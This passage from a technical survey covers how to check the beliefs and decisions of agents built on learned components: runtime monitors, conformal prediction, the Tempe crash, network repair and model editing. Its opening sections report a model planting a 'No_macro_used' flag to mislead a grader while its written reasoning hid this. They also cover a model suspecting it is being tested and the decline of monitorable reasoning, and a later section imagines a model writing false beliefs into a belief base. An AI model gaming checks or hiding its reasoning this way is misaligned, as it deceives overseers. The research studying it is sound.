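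In a more worrying case for checking stated beliefs, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task during training without using macros, which are shorthand for blocks of code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's written reasoning mentioned neither. The variable is a stated belief that a program can read, and a checker that trusted it would have passed the work.

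Models may also suspect that they are being tested. When Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail a fictional engineer, it declined and gave reasons that did not mention a test, but the descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario". The researchers could not confirm this suspicion directly, so they changed the situation in three ways that should strengthen or weaken it, such as making the scenarios more realistic, and the measurements moved as expected. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, checks made before deployment will overstate how well its stated beliefs predict its actions.

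Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

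Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by shifting from its long-term attempt to explain networks completely towards tools that can help with safety soon. Lindsey argues that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce are one way to inspect activations, but they often contain false claims. An engineer could use them to notice that a robot's stated and internal beliefs may differ, but would still need something else to stop the robot.

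### Language models that write for a checker

Hybrid designs let a language model write beliefs or plans but leave the final decision to ordinary code. They differ in how much of the agent remains formal. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, which keeps the belief-desire-intention cycle but stores beliefs and plan conditions as natural-language sentences. A natural language inference model determines whether the beliefs imply a plan's condition. The robot might believe "a worker has just walked out of the corridor" and have a plan for when "the way ahead is clear". A person can follow this easily, but AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, could no longer prove that the robot moves only when it believes the way is clear, because whether it counts as believing this depends on a neural network's output.

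*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a stricter division. Generative models may suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program decides by explicit rules whether to adopt, monitor or revise them. Each intention works like a contract. For a trip to bay 4, the contract could look like this:

```
Before starting    clear(ahead)
While moving       not person(ahead)
At the end         at(bay4)
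```

Ordinary code can test each line of the model's plan against the belief base and cancel the trip if any line fails. Like a shield, this check works for any plan the model writes.

If the model writes its plans in a language such as GWENDOLEN, a tool can also check them before they run. Suppose the model proposes "if not person(ahead), move". A test with working sensors might never reveal a fault, but a checker that tries every combination of percepts would find that the robot moves when the camera delivers neither label. The program could send this counterexample back to the model, request a new plan and check that too.

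How long this takes depends on the agent. The search covers a handful of states for the corridor robot, but it took over an hour for the satellite with three possible thruster faults, which is far too long if the agent needs a new plan during a task. Restricting the model to a grammar in which every "move" follows a test for clear(ahead) avoids the search, but it guarantees only what the grammar can express. The check also has to cover the new plan together with the existing ones, since two plans that are safe separately may interfere with each other.

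A formal belief base of this kind partly solves the faithfulness problem. The interpreter reads clear(ahead) from the base before it moves the robot, so the recorded belief controls the action, whatever the model's activations represent. But if the language model can write to the base, the model controls the action indirectly. Training that rewards completed trips could favour a model that writes clear(ahead) whenever the robot needs to move, just as "No_macro_used" satisfied a requirement that the code broke.

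An engineer can prevent this by recording where each belief came from and letting only the sensors' software write clear(ahead). The language model could still keep notes about pumps and bearings in a separate memory and use them to suggest where the robot should go next. This division keeps the model's flexibility for choosing destinations but prevents it from changing the agent's belief about whether the corridor is clear. It is harder to apply when the safety rule depends on open-ended facts, such as whether the technician has finished repairing the pump. No sensor on the robot detects that, and the only evidence may be a sentence that the model has to interpret.

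## Can a check detect a belief that is consistent but false?

Suppose a worker is standing in the corridor, and the robot's classifier scores the image 0.90 for clear and 0.10 for person. The robot adds clear(ahead) to its belief base and drives towards the worker. Almost every check described so far would allow the robot to do this.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof about decisions | The robot moves only when it believes clear(ahead), and it does believe it |
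| Constraint layer | min(0.90, 1 − 0.10) = 0.90, so the scores pass through unchanged |
| Integrity constraints | clear(ahead) contradicts nothing in the belief base |
| Shield | It reads clear(ahead) from the same belief base and permits the move |
| Recent history | It finds nothing if the classifier made the same mistake on the previous images |

The taxiing aircraft's monitor has the same weakness, because a frozen image of the centre line satisfies it. Verifying the network and the agent together could reveal the fault before deployment, but only if the model of the camera includes a worker who looks like this one.

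Researchers disagree about how much consistent but false beliefs matter. Agiollo and Omicini want symbolic tools to verify each updated belief state, which would be most valuable if the tools could catch such beliefs. Dennis and colleagues prove properties of the agent's decisions and treat the truth of its percepts as a separate assumption.

### Consistency and truth

The robot's beliefs are consistent, since the corridor could be empty. They are true only if it is empty now.

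A check that reads nothing but the belief base cannot always tell the difference. If an empty corridor and an occupied one lead to exactly the same entries, the check must accept both or reject both, however many rules it contains. To do better, it needs a signal that is more likely when the belief is false. Bayes' theorem gives the value of such a signal:

odds that the belief is false after an alarm = odds before × P(alarm | false) / P(alarm | true)

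The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one in 100 of the robot's clear(ahead) beliefs is false. An alarm with a ratio of 20 raises the chance that the belief is false from 1% to about 17%, which is a good reason for the robot to stop. An alarm with a ratio of 1 leaves that chance at 1%.

### Confidence scores

The classifier's own score is the most available signal. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the images that a calibrated classifier scores 0.90 for "clear" show a clear corridor. A robot that moved on every such image would drive towards a person one time in ten. An engineer with a calibrated classifier could therefore require a score of 0.999 before the robot moves.

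Calibration is measured over groups of images, though, and a group can contain a systematic error. Among 10,000 images that score 0.99 for "clear", a calibrated classifier may misclassify 100. All 100 could show crouching workers, and the robot would then be highly confident in a false belief every time it met one. Calibration measured in daylight may also fail at night.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether confidence reveals missed objects. Their detector, which finds road users in laser scans, missed at least one in the area ahead of the car in 918 of 6,019 test frames. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. An alarm based on low confidence scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because frames with misses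 tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame. A missed object may also produce no score at all. The corridor classifier always scores both labels, so it might do better, but its score of 0.90 would not look suspicious either.

### Agreement over time

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a monitor on the detector's activations. Its AUROC was 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. When they set it to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the single-frame version raised a false alarm on 82% of the other frames and the four-frame version on 76%.

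In 1,000 frames, that means about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. The paper presents the monitor as a lightweight warning signal that cannot assure safety by itself. Checking more frames helps little when the cause of an error persists, as when the classifier always misses a crouching worker.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, so another approach is to reject images that look unusual. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried this on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. They combined this check with a monitor of the aircraft's position and angle, and another that compares the network's activations with those from correct detections. The network was wrong on about 202 of every 1,000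 test images, under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (of 202) | Correct results rejected (of 798) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 46 | 159 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar images | 41 | 150 | 1.1 |
| Activations | 40 | 66 | 2.4 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 1.2 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but largely by rejecting many images. Of the 592 images they accepted, 105 (17.7%) still led to errors, a rate not much better than the 20.2% without any monitor.

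The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and other faults to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the unfamiliar-image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which may be the right response to a broken camera. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. The monitor measured only brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), so a fault that left these within their usual range could go undetected.

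*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studied a problem closer to the corridor robot's, which was how to find images in which YOLOv8, a widely used detector, had missed a person. On ordinary photographs, three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. A familiar kind of photograph can still be difficult for a detector if the person in it is partly hidden.

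Their own monitor did much better because they trained it on examples of the detector's failures. It also uses DINO, a general-purpose vision network, as a second source of information about the image. The monitor converts the activations of each network into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and computes

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The monitor rejects an image if the similarity is too low. It had an AUROC of 0.929. At a setting meant to reject 5% of the images that the detector handled correctly, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%.

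This is the best evidence here that a monitor can find confident mistakes from the image alone. However, in the images the monitor accepted, the detector still missed 15.5% of the people. On six collections of unusual images, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the average share detected rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. A robot that processes ten images a second and wrongly rejects 5% of them would also get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

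### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee where the other methods offer only a score. It replaces the classifier's single label with a set of labels, and the robot can stop whenever the set includes person. The threshold comes from a set of labelled calibration images that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each of n calibration images, compute s = 1 − the classifier's score for the correct label.
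2. Choose the error rate α to allow, and find the kth smallest value of s, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this value q.
3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 − score is at most q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest value, q, is 0.92. For the worker in the corridor, 1 − score is 0.10 for clear and 0.90 for person. Both are below q, so the set contains both labels and the robot stops. If the classifier had done better on the calibration images and q were 0.60, the set would contain only clear, and the robot would move.

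The guarantee is

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee is an average over all images. If 97% of the robot's images show an empty corridor, the sets could always omit "person" and still contain the correct label 97% of the time. An engineer can prevent this by computing a separate threshold from images of people. The sets then include "person" for at least 95% of images that show one, on average, but the remaining 5% could include every image of a crouching worker.

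The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from one summer and a new image from the following winter are not exchangeable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this assumption as "all too common". According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the guarantee may also lapse when agents update their safety margins, because their new behaviour can change the data they encounter. For example, a corridor robot that began to stop further from people would see them from distances that were rare in its calibration images.

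Researchers have partial remedies. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the conditions of use. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold using unlabelled data from the new conditions. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on three standard image collections, but it also made the sets larger, which would mean more unnecessary stops for the robot.

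### A second sensor, and errors that coincide

When a belief is false, a second sensor can add another that conflicts with it, making the agent's beliefs inconsistent. If the classifier adds clear(ahead) while the laser rangefinder adds near(object), the integrity constraint fails and the belief revision methods described earlier can respond. The symbolic check detects the conflict, but it depends on the rangefinder for the evidence.

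How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together. If each misses a fraction p of workers, the chance that both miss the same worker is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Let each miss 1%. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both miss 100 workers in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, they both miss 1,090, and with a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5,050. At a correlation of 1, the second sensor adds nothing.

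Errors coincide when they share a cause. Dust can block a camera and a laser at once, and two networks trained on the same photographs may both fail on unusual clothing. DINO processes the same image as the detector it helps to monitor, so neither can find a worker whom the camera did not capture. Testing cannot easily rule out correlation, because joint failures are rare. An engineer who multiplies two error rates assumes that ρ is 0. If ρ were actually 0.1 in this example, the result would be too low by a factor of eleven.

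### A random forest and a Jason agent

*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned classifier with a BDI agent that can overrule it. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, uses a smart building's sensor readings to estimate how many people were in a room. The agent, written in Jason, accepts the estimate if the classifier's confidence is high. Otherwise it uses hand-written plans to produce its own estimate, or abstains. The researchers simulated faults by deleting individual readings at random and cutting out whole periods.

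Over ten runs, the agent intervened 2,156 times and was right in 1,636 cases, or 76%. It made 520 errors, while the random forest made 1,005. The researchers do not state whether both counts cover the same cases. If they do, the random forest was right in 1,151 of the 2,156 cases, and the agent raised that to 1,636. If the 1,005 errors cover the whole test set, the agent can have corrected at most 1,005 answers, so at least 631 of its correct interventions replaced an answer that was already right. The researchers call the results preliminary, and their published table wrongly gives the difference between 199 and 133 as 101 for one run.

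Even on the favourable reading, the study does not address the corridor robot's problem. The agent intervenes only when confidence is low, so it would accept a false estimate made with high confidence. The study also simulates faults as missing readings, which a program can easily detect, whereas a plausible but wrong reading is harder to catch.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

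| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
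| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. A rule that checked the car's beliefs at a single moment would not have exposed the mistake, because at each moment the car had one classification and a predicted path consistent with it.

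A check on recent history could have caught the false belief, because a stationary object does not change position and a vehicle does not become a bicycle. The checker would have needed its own record of past positions and classifications, since the prediction software ignored the old positions. Even the strict rule about vehicles and bicycles would have detected the error 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away. Under the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so an immediate response could have prevented the collision.

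The last 1.2 seconds involved a different fault. The car correctly predicted a collision, but its software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and waited for the human operator to react. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Checking the car's decisions for every possible belief could have exposed this rule before the car was on the road. Even without the delay, though, braking within the software's limits at that point could only have reduced the force of the impact.

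The car had radar, a laser scanner and cameras, but all three fed the same software for classifying and tracking objects, so any error in that software affected the results from all three. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted a separate emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

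Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested several changes together, so it does not show how much keeping the history helped. Software was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

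### An experiment that could settle the matter

These studies use different detectors, data and measures, so they cannot show which check is best for a BDI agent. A direct comparison would run one agent in a simulator, where the truth is always known, and inject the same perception faults for each check. The table lists some faults for the corridor robot and the result that the evidence so far suggests for each.

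| Injected fault | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The classifier alternates between clear and person | Recent history |
| Heavy noise covers the image | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| The classifier steadily labels a worker as clear | Comparison with the rangefinder |
| The camera freezes on an empty corridor | Comparison with the rangefinder |
| Dust blinds the camera and the rangefinder | Possibly detection of unfamiliar inputs |

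Each check would get two scores: the share of false beliefs it rejects before the robot acts on them, and the share of correct beliefs it rejects. Dario and colleagues use similar measures but divide both by the total number of images. Separate denominators are better here because the experimenter decides how often faults occur, and that choice would otherwise affect the scores. Checks should also be compared at the same rate of wrongful rejection, since a check that rejects everything catches every fault. At ten images a second, a limit of one unnecessary stop an hour would allow one wrongful rejection in 36,000 images. Each fault also needs to be repeated many times. If a check catches all 300 independent examples of a fault, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults.

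It would be most informative to measure how often a fault leaves any trace in the belief base. In a real building, a robot that wrongly believes a corridor is empty may also believe that a shift has just ended or that someone has opened the door to bay 4, either of which makes an empty corridor less likely. If most false percepts clash with beliefs of this kind, symbolic checks could catch many of them without another sensor in the corridor. But if the belief base is usually the same as it would be for an empty corridor, adding more rules will not help, and engineers should focus on sensors that fail for different reasons.

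## Can a faulty learned component be patched without new errors?

If a programmer has left the guard off the corridor robot's first plan, they can restore it by changing one line. AJPF can then explore the three reachable states again and confirm that the fault is gone and that the property holds in all of them.

No line of code makes the classifier miss crouching workers. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repairing networks, notes that faults are harder to locate in a black-box network than in a program. Each weight affects the labels of many images, and *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports that changing even one weight can alter a network's output globally.

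### How one correction causes another error

Suppose the classifier's last layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that earlier layers extracted from the image. It computes the score x₁ − 3x₂ and outputs person(ahead) if the score is positive. An image of a crouching worker gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the score is −1 and the classifier misses the worker. An engineer wants to raise this score to at least 1. The smallest repair, measured by the total change in the weights, raises the first weight from 1 to 2.

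| Image | x₁, x₂ | Original: x₁ − 3x₂ | Smallest repair: 2x₁ − 3x₂ | Repair that protects the crate: 4x₁ − 7x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker | 4, 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Crouching worker | 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crate | 5, 3 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Trolley | 5, 2 | −1 | 4 | 6 |

The smallest repair detects the crouching worker but mistakes the crate for a person. The engineer can also require the crate to score at most −1, which increases the total change in the weights from 1 to 7. Both repairs still mistake the trolley for a person, as will any choice of these two weights that detects both workers. The trolley's numbers are one and a half times the crouching worker's plus half the standing worker's, so its score combines their scores in the same way and is positive whenever both of theirs are.

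These new errors only make the robot stop unnecessarily. Correcting a false alarm in the same way could make it miss a worker.

### Retraining on the failures

The usual repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on images the network got wrong. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those images, but nothing guarantees the result for any other image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that retraining from scratch with the failures added to the original data can also introduce new errors. The original data may be private or lost.

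Careful fine-tuning can reduce the number of new errors. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes the repair of a classifier trained on a company's images of cars. The researchers changed only a small number of weights, chosen to avoid disturbing images that the network already classified correctly. They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each, and found one that repaired the fault without causing new errors. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. The result covers only the images they tested.

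### Calculating the smallest repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur patch a component by calculation instead of training. An engineer lists some inputs and the output required for each, and a solver finds the smallest change to one layer that produces all the required outputs, as in the crate example.

In an ordinary ReLU network this problem is NP-hard, because each weight affects both whether a unit is on and what it outputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 1 is off when x = 0.8. Raising w has no effect until w passes 1.25, when the unit switches on and its output begins to rise.

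Their solution is a "decoupled" network with two copies of the weights. One copy keeps its original values and determines which units are on, while the other computes the outputs and is the only one the solver may change. For x = 2, the example unit stays on and outputs 2w − 1, whatever the new w. Because the on/off pattern is fixed, the network's output is linear in the changes to any one layer, and the task becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The solver either returns the smallest change or proves that no change to that layer would work. One drawback is that the output can jump. If the new w is 2, the unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 1.

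For ReLU networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. They then tested 5,466 other points where the original network violated the same property and 5,466 where it was right. Their method corrected 5,176 of the violations and introduced no errors at the points that had been right, while fine-tuning corrected 5,250 and introduced 650 errors. Their method left 290 violations, so the property still doesn't hold for the whole network.

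They also repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters on 752 photographs of a kind that networks often misclassify. Repairing the most suitable layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers that classify text. The engineer also lists examples whose labels must not change. The solver uses a linear approximation, so it repeats the calculation until the actual network meets the repair requirements. In all four experiments, the repaired network classified every listed example correctly. The table shows results for other examples, all of which the network had classified correctly just before the repair.

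| Network and task | Errors repaired | Examples protected | Other correct examples broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 | 800 | 172 of 2,000 |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 | 800 | 146 of 2,000 |
| DistilBERT, whether one text implies another | 47 | 200 | 81 of 500 |
| BERT, whether one text implies another | 50 | 200 | 69 of 500 |

Hsu and colleagues repaired errors caused by sentences altered to fool the network. The repairs carried over to similar errors, and in the sentiment task DistilBERT's accuracy on unseen altered sentences rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. But when they protected no examples, accuracy on ordinary text fell almost to zero. A repair guaranteed to work on the listed inputs can therefore still cause many new errors elsewhere. To prevent this in the corridor robot, the protected list would have to represent everything the camera might see.

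### Editing a fact in a language model

Hsu and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. For these models, researchers have developed editors that change a single stored fact. ROME, one of the best known, alters one weight matrix W. In simplified form, let k be the list of activations that represents the subject of the fact, and v the output that would produce the new answer. The edit is

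W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying by k shows that W′k = v, as intended. For any other list of activations q, the output changes by

(v − Wk)(kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The edit leaves the output for q unchanged only if q is perpendicular to k. It can disturb unrelated facts whose activations overlap with k, and fail to update related facts whose activations do not. Actual editing methods calculate the change more carefully, but they give no formal guarantee.

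*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for both problems with 4,000 edits. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should list Prince among the brother's siblings but should not change its answer about Prince's mother. The scores include only successful edits and questions the model could already answer before the edit. ROME and two other editors averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model. On GPT-2, facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same did so only 34% to 39% of the time. Writing the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave the best results overall without changing any weights.

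### Edits as belief revision

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats an edit as belief revision and asks what a rational agent would believe afterwards, a question that often has no clear answer. An agent that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from some other country. The right conclusion also depends on the agent's other beliefs and on who supplied the information, and an edit usually doesn't include its source. An engineer therefore cannot prove that an edit is correct without deciding what should follow from it, which may be as hard as specifying what a person looks like.

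To get a definite standard, the researchers built an artificial world in which some facts depend on others. A person's occupation, for instance, depends on where they studied. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and gave the same information to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which calculates

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose 10% of the graduates of school A are politicians, compared with 60% at school B. If the chance that someone attended B rather than A rises from 10% to 95%, the chance that they are a politician should rise from 15% to 57.5%.

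After each edit, the model gave the new school correctly. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the reasoner's answer only 1% of the time. Facts about other people hardly changed, so the edits were too narrow rather than too broad. Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on a small model and acknowledge that larger models might do better. The model's probabilities already broke basic rules of logic before any edit, so the edits did not cause all of the incoherence.

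A BDI agent can use reason maintenance to avoid introducing new errors when it corrects a belief, because it records what supports each belief. A neural network has no such record to guide an edit.

### Thousands of edits

An agent used for a long time might need many corrections. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), several earlier editing methods reduced a model's general language ability almost to zero within about 4,000 edits. The paper's own method, which limits the size of the changes, preserved most of that ability through 20,877 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the recent methods that last all rescale each update using running statistics from earlier ones, and that performance collapsed at once when this step was removed. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits, and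 *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) reports that language understanding was stable after 10,000.

The best editing methods no longer ruin the model, but there has been less progress on the consequences of an edit. In September, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still described existing methods as either limited to memorising simple facts or unable to prevent degradation. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a series of edits. GRACE stores exceptions outside the model's weights, and SCR finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt.

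| Method | Edited facts | Same facts, reworded | Unrelated facts | Consequences of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

After edits with AlphaEdit, the most durable weight editor in this comparison, the model lost almost half of the unrelated facts it had known. Ren and colleagues suggest that activations vary very little in some directions, so even a small edit can overwhelm the usual signal there. For example, if activations normally vary by 0.001 in one direction, a shift of 0.01 is ten times the usual variation. They present this as a hypothesis that further tests could refute. They also found that an edited reasoning model may give the new answer at first and then reason its way back to the old fact, which would be a particular problem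 for an agent that reasons before it acts.

### When the agent keeps learning

A learned component's weights can also change without a repair. In 25 of the 98 systems that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, the component can be updated while the agent is in use. The other 73 train it once, and 43 of those rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to handle new situations. Agiollo and Omicini argue that this reliance fails in practice and want more agents to keep learning.

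Each update produces a different network, so a robustness proof or a measured error rate for the old one no longer applies. Proofs that do not depend on the network still hold. The proof that the corridor robot moves only when it believes the way is clear covers every possible label, so changing the classifier does not affect it. The assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for the taxiing aircraft also still holds, because it depends only on the controller and the aircraft's motion.

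For the other proofs, a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that starts from the case splits in the old proof. The earlier example of verification was

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

with x between 0 and 1 and the requirement that y never exceed 0.6. The proof split on whether the second unit is on. Suppose training changes that unit to ReLU(0.9x − 0.5). The same split still works. With the unit off, y = x, which is at most 0.56. With the unit on, y = 0.1x + 0.5, which is at most 0.6. The verifier has to recalculate both ranges, but it does not have to search for a useful split. If a further update changes 0.9x to 0.8x, y reaches 0.7 at x = 1 and the property fails.

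*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions other methods that analyse the difference between two similar networks. The original y never exceeds 0.5, so any update that changes it by at most 0.1 is safe. The change to 0.9x just meets this limit.

These methods save time only if the new network resembles the old one. The 2023 method requires the same architecture, and after a large update the old splits may be of little use. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes reusing case splits between different networks as heuristic. Its own method gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse conclusions, but only when the network stays the same and the question changes. Incremental methods also don't help when the first proof was infeasible, as it is for large language models. Where verification is feasible, engineers can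 train a copy while the agent keeps using the verified version, and switch once the copy has passed. Verification time then limits how quickly the agent can learn.

### Patching around the model

The alternative is to leave the network alone and correct what the agent does with its output. If the classifier misses crouching workers, an engineer can add an exception rule to the agent's program:

```
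if near(object), disregard clear(ahead)
```

AJPF can check the program with the new rule, and deleting the rule restores the old behaviour exactly. Keeping a corrected belief in a separate store, as in *BeliefBank*, patches a wrong fact in a similar way.

An exception needs a condition that the agent can observe. The rule above works because the rangefinder detects the worker whom the classifier misses. A rule that began "if a worker is crouching" would require a detector for crouching workers, which the robot lacks.

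GRACE makes very narrow exceptions. It stores the activations of each corrected input with the new answer, and uses that answer only when later activations are close to the stored ones. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, GRACE answered 99% of the edited questions correctly and left unrelated answers intact, but answered only 28% correctly when the questions were reworded. A looser match would recognise more rewordings but would also apply corrections to the wrong questions. In an image classifier, this kind of exception might correct the answer for one photograph of a crouching worker but not for the next. MEMOIR's own method, which puts the edits in an added module, scored 87% on the edited questions, 78% on reworded ones and 98% on preserving unrelated answers. SCR also recognises rewordings well, but it makes each answer slower because the model has to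 search for and read extra text.

Exception rules cause more problems as they accumulate. Among 200 rules, 19,900 pairs might conflict. Each rule that reads a new percept also doubles the number of combinations that the model checker must try. Ten rules that each read a different new percept would raise the cruise control agent's combinations per step from 16 to 16,384. Rules can also remain after the fault they were written for is gone, and a rule that compensates for an old classifier may overrule correct labels from its replacement. Engineers can limit this by recording the fault behind each rule and testing after every update whether the agent still needs the rule.

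### Evidence that would decide between the two

The comparison by Ren and colleagues supports leaving the weights unchanged when the fault is a wrong fact. It does not settle the question for faults in perception, because an agent cannot search a collection of texts to find out whether a worker is crouching in front of it.

Engineers could compare two ways of patching an agent by giving two copies of it the same series of faults, then repairing one copy by changing its weights and the other by adding exceptions. After each patch, they would measure how often the agent handles new examples of the fault correctly, how many previously correct decisions are now wrong, and how long re-verification and each decision take. They should count the broken decisions separately, because overall accuracy would not change if a patch corrected 50 decisions and broke 50 others. To be 95% confident that a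 patch breaks fewer than one in 1,000 correct decisions, they would need to recheck about 3,000 independent, previously correct cases and find none broken.

Whether adding exceptions or changing the weights works better would probably depend on how the faults are related. Exceptions would work well if most faults were isolated, or if another sensor could detect the conditions that cause them. If the classifier failed on workers in many unusual postures, and no other sensor could detect those postures, each exception would cover too few cases and the list would keep growing. Changing the weights would then be better, provided the protected examples were varied enough to keep new errors rare.
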